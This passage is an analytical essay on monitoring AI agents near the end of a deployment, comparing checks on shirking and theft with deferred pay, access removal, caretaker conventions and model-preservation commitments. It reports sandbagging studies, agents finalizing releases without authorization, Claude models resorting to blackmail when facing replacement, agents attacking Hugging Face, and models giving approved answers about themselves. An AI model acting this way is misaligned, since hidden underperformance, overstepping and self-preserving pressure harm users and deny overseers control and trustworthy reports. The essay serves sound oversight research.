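As an invented example, suppose that workers shirk in 20% of jobs, at a loss of 1 each time, and take something in 0.05% of jobs, at a loss of 200 each time. An AI system without effort costs replaces them. It shirks in only 2% of jobs but takes something just as often as they did.

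| | Share of jobs | Loss each time | Average loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking by the workers | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shirking by the AI system | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Taking by either | 0.05% | 200 | 0.1 |

The workers' shirking costs twice as much as their taking, but the AI system's taking costs five times as much as its shirking, so the advice to shift attention toward taking seems right.

But the company loses 1 from a badly done job whatever the reason. If the system also hurries when its context window seems to be filling up, as some coding agents have done, bad work could return to 20% of jobs. The company would then lose 0.2 per job from bad work again, twice as much as from taking. Bad work causes the larger loss when it affects more than 10% of jobs. The comparison also depends on the loss from taking, which is hard to guess. If that loss were 20 instead of 200, taking would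 lose the company only 0.01 per job on average, less than the remaining shirking.

Tang and colleagues' data show roughly how severe real problems with coding agents are. About 90.5% of the breakdowns led only to extra effort and lost trust for developers, and another 8.4% did easily reversible damage. Only 11 cases, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation.

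There were about 14,600 breakdowns of the least harmful kind and 11 serious cases. For the serious cases to do as much total harm, each would have to be roughly 1,300 times as harmful as one of the minor breakdowns. Deleting a few hours of work probably wouldn't be that harmful, but leaking a customer database might be.

We can't tell from these figures which problem is worse near the end of a deployment. Tang and colleagues didn't classify breakdowns by motive or single out agents about to be replaced. Their AI judge agreed with human experts on severity only 64% of the time, which matters a lot for a category with 11 cases. They also counted only problems that a developer complained about. Developers may overlook taking more often than bad work, since taking needn't spoil the product.

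### What the checks cost and how often they are wrong

Common problems are much easier to find by sampling than rare ones. If 20% of jobs contain bad work, a random sample of 20 jobs has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If taking happens in 0.05% of jobs, the company would have to check about 6,000 jobs for a 95% chance of finding even one case. So it can estimate the quality of the work from a small sample, but it has to check nearly every job for taking, which is affordable only if each check is cheap.

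Cheap checks tend to produce false alarms. Suppose an automated check catches 90% of taking and wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs. Out of 10,000 jobs, 5 involve taking, and the check catches 4 or 5 of them while flagging about 100 honest ones. Only about one alarm in 23 is real. If each alarm costs 2 to investigate, the company spends about 0.02 per job to prevent losses of up to 0.09, so the check is worth running. At 10 per investigation, the company would lose money.

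A quality check with the same accuracy would raise a much smaller share of false alarms, but it could still be a worse use of money. If the AI system shirks in 2% of jobs, nearly two thirds of the alarms would be real. But the check could prevent losses of at most 0.018 per job, while investigating its alarms at 2 each would cost about 0.056 per job. The company would do better with a simpler check, such as confirming that all 50 contracts have notes.

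The timing of a check also matters. The law firm can ask for better notes a week later, but it can't recall a document that has reached a competitor.

False alarms are a practical problem even for careful researchers. Tang and colleagues first used a language model to search the sessions for breakdowns. It flagged 29,896, and a second pass rejected almost half of them. The second pass was worthwhile, since human experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining cases to be genuine.

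Withholding is probably the hardest of the three to detect, because a monitor has to show that the agent could have done better. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests language models with a method that psychologists use on patients they suspect of faking memory loss. On a test with 100 questions and four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, so it suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Small language models that were told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

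In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organizations tested how well people can detect when AI models hide their ability. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. Another team had 160 working hours to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two and wrongly flagging all three of the others.

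The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example reliably restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding ability. Taylor and colleagues note that the first team had deliberately trained its models to hide ability, which may make them harder to detect than a model that learned to do so by accident. Still, a company that acted on classifications this unreliable could easily discard good systems and keep bad ones.

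### Deferred pay

Employers and governments have long had safeguards against misbehavior by departing employees and officials, but some of these work only on an agent that wants particular things.

The economist Edward Lazear proposed in 1979 that employers pay workers less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021) explains that the worker is then always owed money, which gives her a reason to stay, and that the firm pays what it owes to protect its reputation. Lazear used this theory to explain mandatory retirement, since a worker who earns more than she produces would otherwise stay too long.

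Suppose a worker produces output worth 100 a year for ten years. Her employer pays her 90 a year and, unless it has caught her misbehaving, another 100 after she leaves. If the chance of getting caught is one half, misbehaving on her last afternoon costs her 50 in expectation. A salary that rose with seniority, with no payment after she left, would deter her much less that afternoon, because she would already have received nearly all of it.

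*A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts* (Hutchens, 1987) describes Lazear's theory that delayed pay discourages both shirking and malfeasance. The theory implies that employers will use delayed pay less where effort is easy to monitor. The evidence for the theory is mixed. *A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model* (Stern and Todd, 2000) found that pensions and mandatory retirement often go together, which is consistent with the theory, but its estimates rejected the theory's implications for early retirement. The economist Kevin Lang adds that if withholding pay cost nothing, employers would never need to monitor workers for shirking.

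Deferred pay works on any agent that wants the money, whether for a holiday or a political cause. It gives an AI system no reason for restraint if the system has no use for money or will stop running before the payment arrives. But it could work on the company that operates the system. If that company is saving on computing because it knows the law firm is leaving, the firm could hold back part of the fee until it has checked the last contracts.

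### Removing access at departure

Closing a departing employee's accounts stops him from using them to copy designs, whether he hopes to get rich or to finish a product that his employer abandoned. But closing them on his last day is too late to prevent thefts in the weeks before he leaves, which CERT's cases suggest are common. It also doesn't prevent poor work.

*Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*, from Apollo Research, argues that AI models with privileged access pose much the same risk as human insiders, and that organizations haven't yet adapted their insider-risk policies to them. Unlike with human insiders, it can be unclear when an AI system has departed. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude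 Sonnet 4.5 on November 30.

After the retirement date, the model can no longer act through that service, but an account it opened in a customer's system might still exist, and a payment it scheduled might still go out. The next model may also inherit the same permissions. A customer looking for leftover access would therefore learn more by checking which jobs still need it than by checking which model has retired.

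### Caretaker conventions

Outgoing governments present a different problem, because they need to keep their powers until someone replaces them. In Australia, a government becomes a caretaker when the House of Representatives is dissolved for an election. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024), it should then avoid major policy decisions that would commit the next government, significant appointments, and major contracts, while ordinary administration continues. One reason for the conventions is that nobody can hold ministers accountable in the usual way after the House is dissolved, which is very close to the definition of a last period.

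Whether a contract counts as major depends on its value, whether it is routine, and whether it entrenches a policy that the parties disagree about. If a big decision can't wait, the minister would usually consult the opposition but doesn't need its agreement. A government once approved urgent drought aid this way. The conventions aren't legally binding. According to PM&C, business also continues as usual right up to the dissolution, so a government that wants to commit its successor can rush decisions through before then.

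Under such a rule, the mayor would have to put off her tram line whether she believed in it or owned land near the terminus. The rule is useful because nobody would have to work out her motive, but it would delay good projects along with bad ones. It also couldn't make her attend committee meetings, and it might give her an excuse to do less.

The conventions suggest that monitors of AI systems should pay more attention to commitments an agent makes just before its job ends, such as a long contract, a new account with broad powers or an instruction that will run for years. A monitor can notice such commitments without knowing whether the agent was pursuing a goal.

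### Promises to retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, takes a different approach by trying to make retirement less threatening. The company promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it and record any preferences it has about future models, but the company didn't promise to act on them.

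The announcement gives several reasons, including the interests of users and researchers and, "most speculatively," the welfare of the models. Another is safety, because in tests some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred, however, to argue for its survival by ethical means.

Whether preservation helps with this depends heavily on the motive. It might reassure a model that wants to keep existing, but a model that wants to finish a task gains nothing from stored weights unless somebody runs it again. Even a model that wants to survive may not accept that stored weights are enough. *Model weight preservation*, an essay that welcomes the commitments as a precedent, compares storing weights to preserving a person's DNA, and points out that few people would expect to survive death because someone might later make humans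 with the same genes. The essay also relays Olle Häggström's concern that keeping the weights of a model with extremely dangerous abilities could be reckless because someone might steal them.

The promise has a further weakness if we take the earlier model literally. An AI system that values its own survival has less to lose from retirement once its weights are safe, so it has less reason to resist retirement, but the threat of retirement also deters it less. In the earlier example, taking was worth 5 to the agent and carried an expected loss of 8 before the last period. If preservation cuts the value of staying from 12 to 4, that loss falls to 4, and taking becomes worthwhile even before the last period. Deferred pay avoids this problem because a worker who misbehaves forfeits it, whereas Anthropic promised to keep the weights however a model behaves. Nobody knows whether any current AI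 system weighs its future like this, so the risk is theoretical.

There is little evidence so far on what the commitments have achieved. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who would miss it, and Anthropic then published guidance for them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* covers the first full retirement under the commitments, on January 5, 2026. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to paying users and gave it a place to publish essays, as it had requested. The update reports no measurement of any effect on safety.

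Opus 3 said in an interview that it was at peace with its retirement, but calm answers are weak evidence of a model's preferences. Anthropic calls these interviews an imperfect way to learn them, because the context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on a later model, concludes that the model had apparently learned to give approved answers about itself.

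The improvement in Claude's blackmail scores isn't evidence that the commitments reduce misbehavior either, because it began before Anthropic announced them, and Anthropic attributes it to changes in training. A better test would be to run the same replacement scenario with and without a truthful description of the commitments and compare how often the model misbehaves.

### Should a company shift its attention to taking?

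There is a good case for shifting some monitoring from shirking to taking. If AI systems shirk less than people, a company can spend less on detecting idleness and use the savings to pay for checks on access and transfers. Taking also becomes more dangerous as companies give agents more access, and its effects are often harder to undo. Tang and colleagues found that agents working from the command line, where developers tend to hand over broader tasks, were more likely to do damage outside the code they were working on. Users will probably complain about a bad answer, but they may never find out that an agent copied a file.

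Dropping quality checks to make room for monitoring of access and transfers would be a mistake. Hurrying, careless habits and an operator's wish to save on computing all produce bad work, even when the AI system has no effort cost. Withholding is an even stronger reason to keep the checks, because an agent that secretly does a job badly to protect a goal may never open a file without authorization. In that case, a company that monitored only access and transfers would find nothing wrong.

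Companies should also monitor AI systems throughout a deployment, not just at the end. Systems can misbehave even when they aren't facing replacement, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Companies also need records from the whole deployment to tell whether behavior changes at the end.

Quality checks also let a company see whether its assumptions are still true. In the invented example, it made sense to focus on taking because the AI system did bad work in only 2% of jobs. If an update to the system raised that to 20%, a company that had stopped reading the work would still assume it was 2%.
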